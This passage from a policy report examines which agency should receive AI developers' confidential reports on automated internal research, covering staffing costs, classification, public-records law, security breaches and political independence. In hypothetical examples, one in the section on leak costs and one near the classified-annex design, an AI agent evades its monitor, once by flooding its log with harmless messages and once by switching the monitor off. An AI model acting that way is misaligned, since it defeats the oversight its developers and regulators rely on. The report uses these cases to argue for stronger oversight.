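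CAISI may struggle to keep the staff who can understand the reports. In October the White House was planning to take three of CAISI's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Losing three senior people would hurt a small body badly, especially if they were the ones who remembered how a company had explained its figures the previous year.

### The cost of reading and checking

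If six developers each filed four quarterly reports and two material-change reports a year, the recipient would receive 36 reports. If each report took three reviewer-weeks, including questions to the company, the recipient would need 108 weeks of work, or about two and a half full-time staff at 44 working weeks a year. The work would arrive unevenly, however. If all six quarterly reports came in the same week, three reviewers would need six weeks to review them, almost half the time until the next batch.

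Examiners would have to visit the companies to establish whether the figures in their filings were accurate, and METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic gives an idea of the effort involved. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's investigators interviewed about 15 key staff. Two Anthropic researchers met with the investigators frequently and spent substantial time collecting data. METR changed its view of what might slow further progress several times as it received more detailed information, and it still wasn't confident when it finished. A short visit would probably have produced a less accurate report.

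The size of METR's team is unconfirmed, so this estimate assumes that the recipient sends four examiners to each developer for 11 weeks once a year. Six visits would take 264 person-weeks, which is the work of six full-time staff and more than twice the time needed to read the reports. The recipient would then need eight and a half full-time staff in total. At $300,000 each a year, including overheads, they would cost about $2.6 million, roughly a sixth of CAISI's funding in 2026.

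That is affordable even if the assumptions are too low by half. It is harder to find six examiners who can discuss research on equal terms with a developer's best researchers and will work for a government salary.

### Ways to borrow expertise

Secondments could bring in people who know how a leading company works. But an engineer on loan from one of the six developers shouldn't examine her own employer, and the other five won't want to show her their secrets. She could instead help write the measurement rules or train permanent staff. A university researcher would have fewer conflicts but probably less knowledge of current practice. A one-year secondment would cover only four quarterly filings, so anyone on loan would leave just as they became good at comparing them.

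Contractors from the national laboratories could check computing logs, but they would be less help in judging whether Anthropic's task list reflects how its researchers work.

Outside evaluators such as METR have already done this kind of investigation, but on the companies' terms. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic denied a few of METR's requests for data and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public report. One of Anthropic's founders said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. In June, OpenAI had the legal right to block any METR conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. METR said it did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

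Congress could fix much of this by giving evaluators a right to the records and the recipient a right to the full report. Anthropic has already promised several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own employees. The recipient would still need staff who could find the weak points in a 100-page report, or it would be trusting the evaluator instead of the company.

Borrowing CAISI's staff would be the quickest remedy, but it would fail when both bodies needed the same people, for example if a material-change report arrived while CAISI was testing a model before release. A written agreement could reserve a fixed number of staff for the filings. Software is easier to share. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of evaluations, for others, including at least one government unit, to use.

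The best arrangement would be a permanent group of three or four people who read every filing and so remember the earlier ones. CAISI staff and outside evaluators would join them for visits and provide the specialised skills that the group lacked.

### How to test the readers

A recipient can test its expertise before it receives a real filing. New staff who haven't seen METR's review could read Anthropic's original February report and list its faults. If they found the miscounted answer but missed the possibility of rapid acceleration before full automation, they would still be poor judges of the risk, even though they could proofread a report well.

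Once filings arrive, the staff should be able to recalculate a figure from a company's raw records and explain any difference to its engineers. They should also write down what they expect from the developer's next model, based on the filings, and compare this with the test results. Repeated surprises would suggest that they were misreading the reports or asking for the wrong figures. The recipient should repeat these exercises after its most experienced reader leaves, to check that its expertise doesn't depend on one person.

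## Whether the recipient can keep the reports secret

The raw records that let an expert check a company's figures are also the ones most worth stealing. A recipient that asked for the right records would soon hold a very valuable archive of several companies' secrets.

### What a leak would cost

A quarterly filing could reveal how a developer divides research among its AI agents, which experiments the agents run unsupervised and how the developer catches their mistakes. A rival that obtained the filing could copy methods that had taken the developer months to find. A foreign state that obtained it could pass the methods to its own developers, and no American court could undo the damage.

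Incident reports would expose weaknesses. For example, if a developer reported that an agent got past a monitor by flooding its log with harmless messages, an attacker who read the report could use the same method until engineers fixed the monitor.

Some of the contents would also affect share prices. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, two of the leading developers are reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, in offerings that could be among the largest in history. An investor who knew that one of them had automated twice as much of its research as the other could profit by trading on that knowledge. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose forms inspired the August 2026 blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, and read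 companies' unpublished earnings. Traders allegedly used this information to make more than $4 million.

These secrets lose their value at different speeds. The unpublished earnings stopped being useful once the companies announced them, and a weakness matters much less once it is fixed, but a research method may stay valuable for a year or more. The recipient needs old figures to compare quarters but seldom needs old descriptions of methods, so it could delete the descriptions early. A federal agency may destroy records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives, so a federal recipient would need to have that schedule in place before the first filing arrived.

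Developers also hold all of this information on their own networks, and a spy might find it easier to recruit one of their employees. The extra risk from reporting is therefore smaller than the value of the archive suggests. But reporting does add risk, because a thief who broke into the archive could get the methods of every company that reports, rather than just one.

### Clearances, secure rooms and separate networks

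An agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor a person for a security clearance, and only for a job that requires one. She then completes a long questionnaire about her finances, foreign contacts, past drug use and other matters. Investigators check her answers and, for the higher levels, interview people who know her. If an official grants the clearance, she signs a lifelong secrecy agreement. Even then, she may see a particular document only if her work requires it.

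The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most of these investigations, took an average of about eight months to process a Top Secret case in late 2024. Waiting times for 2026 are unconfirmed. Some people can start earlier on an interim clearance. But an engineer on a one-year secondment who had to wait eight months would have only four months left, enough for one or two rounds of quarterly filings.

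A company that stores classified material needs a facility clearance and a sponsor, and its senior managers need their own clearances. The government also examines whether foreign owners could influence the company. This review may take time for leading developers that have accepted money from investors in Asia and the Gulf. Officials must also approve the room where staff read the material. For the most sensitive intelligence, the room needs controlled entry and protection against eavesdropping, and nobody may bring in a phone.

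Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so an attacker can't reach them by sending an employee a malicious email. An agency can keep a report on such a network, where only people with access to the network can read it, while the report remains legally unclassified. This would give developers much of the protection they want without a dispute over whether the government may classify their research.

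The NSA and the Energy Department have such networks, but CAISI has less existing infrastructure. A House Science Committee hearing charter (2026) lists unclassified work among CAISI's tasks, although CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments.

### When the government may classify a company's research

A sensitive report is classified only if a government official formally decides to classify it. The main rules are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An official can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced on its behalf or controls it. The subject must be on a list that includes scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The order forbids officials to classify information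 to restrain competition, prevent embarrassment or conceal a violation of the law.

Research that a developer does with its own money and computers will usually fail the condition about ownership and control. Reporting the research to the government does not clearly change that, because the order defines control in terms of the agency that originated the information. If Congress wants the recipient to be able to classify companies' reports, it should therefore say so in the statute.

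The government can classify its own work on the filing. If an NSA analyst wrote a note matching a developer's account of a theft to a known foreign group, the agency could classify the note while the developer's account stayed unclassified. The government can also classify research that a developer does under a classified contract.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, by contrast, information about the design of nuclear weapons is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. No official has to classify it first, and the government has long maintained that the rule applies even to private people who work out the information themselves. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but abandoned the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. No higher court decided whether the rule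 was constitutional.

If an AI agent worked out part of a nuclear weapon design during a test, the transcript could be Restricted Data while it was still on the developer's server. The developer couldn't lawfully attach it to an ordinary filing and would need instructions from cleared staff at the Energy Department. A method for making agents write better training code isn't Restricted Data, however dangerous its consequences might be.

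Most reports on internal research would instead be controlled unclassified information, which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Staff need a lawful government purpose to handle it, but not a clearance. Much of this information would also be trade secrets, which are a form of property. Information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A company doesn't lose its rights by filing a trade secret with the government if the recipient keeps it confidential.

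### Public-records law

Anyone may ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency must release the rest where it can reasonably separate the two.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so it would protect most of a filing. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The agency should normally warn a company before releasing such information, and the company can then sue to stop the release. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official who leaks the information can lose her job and go to prison for up to a year.

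Exemption 3 protects information that another statute requires or allows an agency to withhold. It is more reliable than Exemption 4 because the agency doesn't have to prove that each figure is commercially sensitive. But a statute passed since 2009 qualifies only if it expressly cites Exemption 3, so a bill that only called the reports "confidential" would leave developers relying on Exemption 4. Older statutes can also cause trouble, because courts have disagreed about some of them, which the Justice Department marks in its list of qualifying laws.

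The Defense Production Act has its own confidentiality clause. If BIS again used the Act to collect reports, a company could request confidential treatment, and officials could not publish the information unless the president decided that withholding it was against the interest of national defence. Deliberately leaking it would be a crime. But most of the Act is temporary, so Congress would have to keep renewing it.

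The 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information and the 2022 law on infrastructure incidents both exempt the reports they cover from FOIA, but neither exempts research filings in general. Protect Democracy notes that the 2015 law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Information shared before a lapse stays protected, but a company deciding whether to report during those weeks had no assurance that its report would be.

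| Recipient | Main protection against public requests | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | FOIA Exemption 4; Trade Secrets Act | A court can order release |
| BIS | Exemption 4; export-control law; Defense Production Act, where it applies | Exceptions for the national interest or national defence |
| Energy Department | Exemption 4; Atomic Energy Act for nuclear secrets | The nuclear rules don't cover AI research |
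| NSA | A 1959 law that lets it withhold information about its activities | Outsiders can check very little |
| CISA | The 2015 and 2022 cyber laws | They cover threats and incidents, not research in general |
| Super Intelligence Force | FOIA may not apply, since it advises the president | Untested in court |
| Cal OES | State exemption for incident reports and internal-use assessments | Doesn't bind a federal agency that receives a copy |
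| New York's office | State exemption for the same two kinds of report | Doesn't bind a federal agency that receives a copy |
| Congress | FOIA doesn't apply | A committee can decide to publish |
| UK AISI | Exemptions for confidential and commercially sensitive information | A public-interest test can apply to commercial material |
| EU AI Office | Confidentiality article of the AI Act | EU law also gives a right of access to documents |

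California and New York differ in how carefully officials must treat the reports. When California officials pass a report on, they "shall strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. New York's office "may consider, at its discretion" the same risks, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The New York exemption also explicitly covers assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which suggests that the office will receive these as well as incident reports.

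### What past breaches show about the candidates

Legal protection does not stop hackers, and the main federal candidates have all had security breaches. In the SolarWinds intrusion, which came to light in December 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to a network-management program. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that nearly 18,000 customers received the compromised update, though the attackers pursued far fewer of them. The victims included the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments. The Energy Department said that the malware had reached only its business networks and had not affected its essential national-security work.

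In 2023 a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and other officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major incidents, found that the intruders had access for at least six weeks. It called the intrusion preventable and mainly blamed Microsoft's security culture. The State Department, another victim, discovered the intrusion because it had paid for more detailed logs and set up its own alert. The same precautions might help a recipient notice a theft of AI reports within days instead of months.

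The 2024 breach at CISA is the closest parallel to a theft of developers' filings. In January, intruders entered through a flaw in Ivanti remote-access software, four days after CISA had ordered other agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same product. They reached a system where chemical plants had filed their security plans and confidential assessments of their vulnerabilities. CISA told the companies that it had found no evidence of stolen data and that the information was encrypted, but warned that unauthorised access was possible.

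In July 2025, attackers used a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter systems at the Energy Department, including its nuclear-weapons agency, NNSA. The department said the attack affected a very small number of systems, which it attributed to its widespread use of Microsoft's cloud service. There is no detailed official confirmation of what the attackers saw at NNSA, so the claim that the damage was limited comes almost entirely from the department itself.

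In all four cases the attackers got in through commercial products that many agencies use, so the breaches are weak evidence for choosing one department over another. They are better evidence for keeping the reports off any system connected to the internet. Fewer outside break-ins to classified networks are publicly known, though the government might not announce one.

People with clearances can also steal secrets. Edward Snowden, a contractor with a Top Secret clearance, copied a vast number of NSA documents in 2013. Three years later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. Reports would be at lower risk of an ordinary hack at the NSA than at Commerce, but many more people with clearances would work near them. Limiting access to named readers and logging every document they open would help at either agency.

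### Protect Democracy's request for the federal framework

Secrecy can spread beyond the companies' own information, as it did with the voluntary framework that the White House completed under Executive Order 14409. On 3 August 2026 an official acknowledged that the document was unclassified, but said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The administration briefed selected companies the next day. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the framework was expected to set the rules on confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure that apply when the government gets early access to a model. Because these rules are secret, outsiders can't judge how well the government protects the models it receives.

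On 7 August Protect Democracy asked BIS, the Treasury and two White House offices for the framework, the terms of participation and the legal authority for the scheme. By the end of the month BIS and the Treasury had not acknowledged the requests, according to a sworn declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The organization sued on 1 September.

The White House science office then produced 132 pages with nearly everything of substance redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes pictures of many of the greyed-out pages. The non-profit narrowed its request in mid-September. On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them.

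Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the index that came with this answer lists the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July, as exempt on grounds that include national security. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but an official had called the framework unclassified in August. The government may classify a document after someone requests it if a senior official takes personal responsibility for the decision, but it is unconfirmed whether this happened. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

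Most of the other records are messages telling developers which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government withheld these messages partly because it had taken the names from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. This should reassure a developer worried about FOIA, because officials protected commercial information from a determined requester with lawyers, and existing law gave them several grounds for doing so.

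There are good reasons to keep part of the scheme secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass them, and thieves could use a list of early users to work out where to look for the model. But neither reason explains why the public can't see the procedure or its legal basis. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared the framework to bank supervision, in which outside auditors know what counts as a violation (Rocco, in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked for the framework's release.

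Congress could avoid this problem by publishing everything that applies to all developers, including the reporting form, the definitions, the list of offices that may read a filing, and the legal basis for the duty to report. A researcher could then point out that a definition misses some kind of automation without seeing any company's answers.

### Who is shut out

With limited exceptions, only American citizens can get security clearances. Requiring clearances would therefore exclude many of the people who best understand AI research, because the field depends heavily on scientists born abroad. It could even keep an engineer who wrote an incident report out of a meeting about the government's classified analysis of that report. The recipient would have to choose its readers from a smaller group and wait a long time for their clearances.

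Secrecy also leaves mistakes uncorrected. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* says that developers can neither examine the NSA's classified benchmarks nor verify that it treats every company alike. The NSA helps write the benchmarks and has the final say on which models are covered. The memo proposes that research centres the Pentagon already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. These centres have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for income. They would write a classified technical report, and the NSA would still decide which models are covered.

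The memo estimates that this would cost $30–75 million in the first year, at least twice CAISI's funding in 2026, and $20–50 million a year after that. Most of the money would pay for testing models, so reading filings should cost much less. The same idea could work for the reports. Each year, a small group of outsiders with security clearances could re-examine a sample of the recipient's conclusions and tell Congress how many they disagreed with.

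### An unclassified filing with a classified annex

The recipient can avoid much of this drawback by protecting each part of a report according to its sensitivity, instead of protecting the whole report as strictly as its most sensitive page. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation separates public summaries from confidential filings, but it doesn't describe a classified part. Congress often asks agencies for an unclassified report with a classified annex, and it could adapt that format for developers' filings.

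Suppose the developer in the invented example, where human review fell, files its next report. The contents might be divided as follows:

| Part | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | How the company oversees its agents, and whether human review rose or fell | Anyone |
| Main filing, unclassified but confidential | Computing shares, numbers of changes, review rates and the company's explanation | The recipient's permanent staff and approved experts |
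| Restricted appendix, also unclassified | An unrepaired flaw in the monitor; details of valuable research methods | A few named people, on a separate network |
| Classified annex, written by the government | Signs that a foreign group had tried to exploit the flaw | Cleared staff who need it |

In this design, a machine learning expert without a clearance could still work out why review fell. The government would write the annex, so the developer wouldn't need a facility clearance just to file a report. A developer with classified information of its own to report would use a separate secure channel.

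The recipient could reduce its holdings further by leaving the most sensitive records at the company, where an examiner could read them and take away only her findings. A hacker who broke into the recipient would then find the review rates but not the code behind them. The company would have to preserve the originals, and the recipient would need a way to detect changes made after a visit. The company could give the recipient a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone edits the file but doesn't reveal its contents.

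A developer might put an embarrassing fact in the restricted appendix so that fewer people read it. To discourage this, the statute could require the developer to give a reason for each restriction and let the recipient move material back into the main report. Details that are harmless on their own may also reveal a secret when combined with details in other parts, so one person should read the whole report before any part goes out.

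The main filing should always state that an appendix or annex exists and give its general subject. Otherwise an expert who sees only the main filing might conclude that the company's monitor was working, even though a colleague with access to the rest has read how an agent switched it off.

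## Whether the recipient is independent of industry promotion and political control

The secrecy that protects a developer's methods can also make a warning easier to suppress. If only a dozen officials may read a report, a single order from a superior could stop them from sharing its conclusions.

A duty to help an industry grow gives the recipient's staff a reason to discount bad news. Political control lets people outside the recipient decide what happens to its findings, whatever its staff think. They might suppress a finding that embarrasses the government, or exploit one that damages a company they dislike.

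In the invented example, the developer's human review fell. An office with a promotion mandate might accept the company's explanation that better agents need less checking, because a harsher conclusion would hurt a leading American firm. An office under political control might reach the harsher conclusion, but a political official might then tell it to leave the case out of its annual report. The official might instead ask for the company's filing a week before the company bids for a government contract. More expert readers would help an office recognize the weak explanation, but they could not prevent the official from interfering.

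### Three agencies that lost their promotional role

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both developing nuclear power and licensing reactors. By the early 1970s some of the government's reactor scientists doubted that emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown, and public hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that the commission had played down their doubts. Congress split the commission in 1974. The Senate committee that handled the reorganisation described it as a response to growing criticism of a basic conflict between the two roles. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and another agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over reactor development and weapons.

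In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's inquiry, the Kemeny Commission, found that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional philosophy still influenced its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It also found that the new regulator was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it neglected wider safety questions. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission, which may help to explain these findings.

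The split also did not protect the regulator from later presidents. On 23 May 2025 the White House issued an order to reform it, criticising its caution and setting deadlines for licensing decisions. The following month Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar double role from 1958, when Congress told it to promote air travel as well as make it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida after a fire in its cargo hold, killing all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold was one of the causes, and it criticised the FAA's supervision of ValuJet's maintenance. In October 1996, before the board had reported, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote air travel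 and made safety its highest priority, although the law still requires the FAA to encourage the development of civil aviation.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A House committee found that the FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees, and that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's urging. The FAA had lost its duty to promote aviation more than twenty years earlier, but it still relied on Boeing's engineers to tell it whether Boeing's aircraft were safe. A recipient that relied on staff seconded from AI developers could end up in the same position.

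The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected the government's share of the income and inspected the rigs. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. A month later the Interior Secretary ordered the agency split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. The presidential commission on the spill concluded that the pursuit of revenue had weakened safety oversight. It also found that the agency lacked the money, training and expertise to keep up with deepwater drilling. The commission wanted the head of offshore safety to serve a fixed term to protect the position from political interference, but Congress didn't enact this. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the new safety bureau was still investigating incidents under procedures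 that predated the spill.

These cases are good evidence that a combined mandate can distort oversight, but weaker evidence of how much it does. The inquiries also blamed poor expertise and weak supervision, and combined agencies that work well don't prompt inquiries. After the splits, one official no longer had to weigh growth or revenue against safety, but the new bodies still lacked enough experts and still depended on the companies. Congress should still keep any promotional duty away from the people who read AI developers' reports, since doing so has almost no downside, but it shouldn't expect much from that step alone.

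### What the candidates are supposed to promote

The Commerce Department's main mission, as Transformer quotes it, is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities". This gives officials a reason to hesitate before restricting a profitable developer, though it doesn't oblige the department to favour any particular one.

The delay over Megaspeed, the data-centre company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, may be an example. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Treasury, the War and State departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the trade blacklist for months, but "Commerce has the pen". Ya Libnan's *Nvidia scandal* (2026), which republishes an Axios article, adds that Trump had supported action three times. The Commerce Department called Axios' reports false. Even if Bessent is right, the department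 may have delayed for reasons other than its mission to promote growth. But these accounts suggest that a single department can hold up a response that several other agencies want, and that pressure from the president can sometimes favour stricter action.

The other federal candidates have more specific reasons to want AI to succeed. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the Genesis Mission, his department's AI programme, would "ensure that America is the global leader in artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Launches Genesis Mission*. Trump also signed a memorandum that directs the national-security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). He told the Super Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" while protecting the interests of all Americans, according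 to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. The task force's report must cover civil liberties and standards for advanced models, but also the consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

| Candidate | Stated purpose | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department (CAISI and BIS) | Conditions for economic growth | American business, including AI developers |
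| Energy Department | Security and prosperity through science and technology | American leadership in AI, through Genesis |
| Pentagon, including the NSA | Military forces that can deter war | Its own rapid adoption of AI |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinating federal policy so that America leads in AI, and protecting Americans | American leadership in AI |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (UK AISI) | Faster innovation and investment; safe development of technology | British science and technology |
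| California's Office of Emergency Services | Protecting lives and property in emergencies | No industry |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | Supervising finance and helping the state's financial industry grow | Finance, but not AI |

Of the candidates, California's emergency office has the mission least likely to conflict with reading the reports honestly, but it is also among those with the least expertise. New York's financial regulator has a mandate to promote the financial industry rather than AI, which should do little harm here. Its examiners may also have some practice in keeping promotion separate from regulation.

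The federal candidates also share the aim of promoting American AI, so moving CAISI to another department wouldn't remove it. Executive Order 14409 was meant partly to ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI innovation", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), and each department answers to the president who set that aim. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that he also called fears about AI a "hoax" in September, while ten House members from both parties were asking for legislation on oversight. An official who took an alarming filing to the White House that week would have risked displeasing the president.

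An agency with a mandate to promote the AI industry has less reason to soften a finding that competitors and investors will never see, so it may assess confidential reports more honestly than public ones. But if its staff do soften a finding in a confidential report, outsiders have little chance of noticing.

### The institutes' new names

The word "safety" was removed from the names of both technical institutes in 2025. In February the British government replaced it with "security" and said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The change narrowed the institute's subject but did not give it the job of promoting an industry, which its parent department clearly had.

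The American change, four months later, went further. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes the Trump administration as refocusing the institute towards "innovation" over "safety". The administration also put "innovation" in the institute's name. The autumn 2026 name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, makes advancing innovation part of the centre's stated purpose.

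Both institutes kept testing dangerous capabilities after their names changed, so the names are a better guide to which findings their political superiors would like to hear than to what their staff do. A scientist at the AI Safety Institute who reported that a company was automating its research recklessly would have been serving the institute's stated purpose, whereas her successor at CAISI might have to explain how the same finding advanced innovation.

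### CAISI's year under the White House

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House removed him after four days. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

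Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, according to a senior Commerce official cited in a report by The Information, which Reuters relayed. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. If this account is true, the department itself invited some of the White House's later influence.

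In May CAISI took down the announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to the Hindustan Times reprint, White House officials ordered the removal while finishing Executive Order 14409.

The week after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman responded that many agencies were contributing and that the whole administration was working closely together. OpenAI pressed officials to preserve CAISI's role.

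The government had a reasonable case for pausing publication, because a public account of how well a model hacks could help criminals and the agencies needed time to agree on what to withhold. But the White House finished its testing framework in August, and CAISI still wasn't publishing in November. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* names two assessments that CAISI published before the halt, but both were of Chinese models, so they are poor evidence of how freely CAISI could have criticised an American developer even then.

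Fall resigned in July after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's departure without explaining it. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also took over as acting director. That month the White House launched the Gold Eagle scheme for reporting software vulnerabilities, and NDTV noted that the named participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI.

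On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain in an unclassified letter how it decided to limit access to advanced models. They warned that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. On this view, unpredictable political control harms the industry as well as its oversight, so anyone promoting the industry should want clear rules too.

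In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unconfirmed whether this was the October plan or a separate one.

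Much of this history depends on anonymous officials, but outsiders can confirm that two directors left within four months, the May announcement disappeared, and the assessments stopped. These events are good evidence that the White House can influence who leads CAISI and what it publishes. There is no public evidence that anyone changed the content of a finding.

A recipient of reports on internal research would publish little anyway, so the halt on publication would mainly affect its annual summary. Burns's removal is more troubling, because most people who can interpret these reports have worked for a leading developer. If a quarrel between the president and an expert's former employer can end the expert's job, the recipient may lose the person best able to interpret the reports when the quarrel makes independent judgement most necessary.

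### Whether closeness to the president helps

Critics of the November arrangement fear that the White House will alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national-security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should explain such decisions in public.

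Others replied that working closer to Trump could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The June decisions about Mythos and Fable give some support to the claim about prominence, since people closer to the president made them and CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence. Protecting an institute's independence does little good if nobody in the White House listens to it. The claim about money has less support, since the bill that would double CAISI's appropriation came from Congress.

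UK AISI is also close to the head of government, because its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, but it still publishes research. CAISI should be able to warn the president directly, and his staff should be able to ask it questions, but they don't need the power to decide whether a warning also goes to Congress, or to take a copy of a company's filing for some other purpose.

Political control can also bring back industry influence. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force*. The reported charter lists David Sacks, another venture capitalist and the former AI czar, as an outside participant. Neither man's background proves a conflict of interest, and Kupor has said that the government will check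 companies' claims itself. But an adviser whose fund owned shares in one developer should never see a filing from its rival. If reports reached the White House informally, it would be hard to find out whether he had seen one.

NDTV reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an independent, industry-led body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. The people reading the developers' reports would then be somewhat independent of the White House, but much less independent of the companies. A government recipient would still have to check the body's work.

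### Fixed terms and removal for cause

A fixed term sets when an appointment ends, but does not by itself stop a president from firing the appointee sooner. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the monthly employment figures, has a four-year term. Trump fired Erika McEntarfer from that post in August 2025, hours after the bureau had published weak figures, and claimed without evidence that they were rigged. The head of the body that receives AI developers' reports would also produce figures that a president might dislike.

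Congress has often allowed a president to dismiss certain officials only for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld this rule for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The rule has since become much less secure. In 2020 the Court struck it down for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a single director with considerable power rather than one of several commissioners.

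Trump then began dismissing members of multi-member commissions too. The Office of Rep. Ed Case's *Actions Taken by U.S. Representative Ed Case in Opposition to Trump Administration* (2026) lists legal briefs he joined in cases over removals from the FTC, the National Labor Relations Board, the Merit Systems Protection Board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. In several orders in 2025, the Supreme Court let the dismissals stand while the cases continued. In one, it said the president may generally remove officials who exercise executive power on his behalf, with narrow exceptions, and indicated that the Federal Reserve was a special case. In December 2025 it heard arguments on whether to overrule the 1935 decision. Its final ruling is unconfirmed.

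A new AI regulator would have a weak claim to an exception, because its powers to demand records and fine companies are executive. A body that only read reports and advised Congress might have a stronger claim, but protecting it would matter less because it would have less power. Congress could still include the rule, with a clause that keeps the rest of the statute in force if a court strikes the rule down, but the statute shouldn't depend on it.

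Much has also changed at the FTC, even though its independence has not been formally abolished. Trump removed its two Democratic members in March 2025, leaving only Republicans, although the law requires seats for people outside the president's party. Its chairman now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force and reports through it to the president and his chief of staff.

### Warnings that don't need the president's permission

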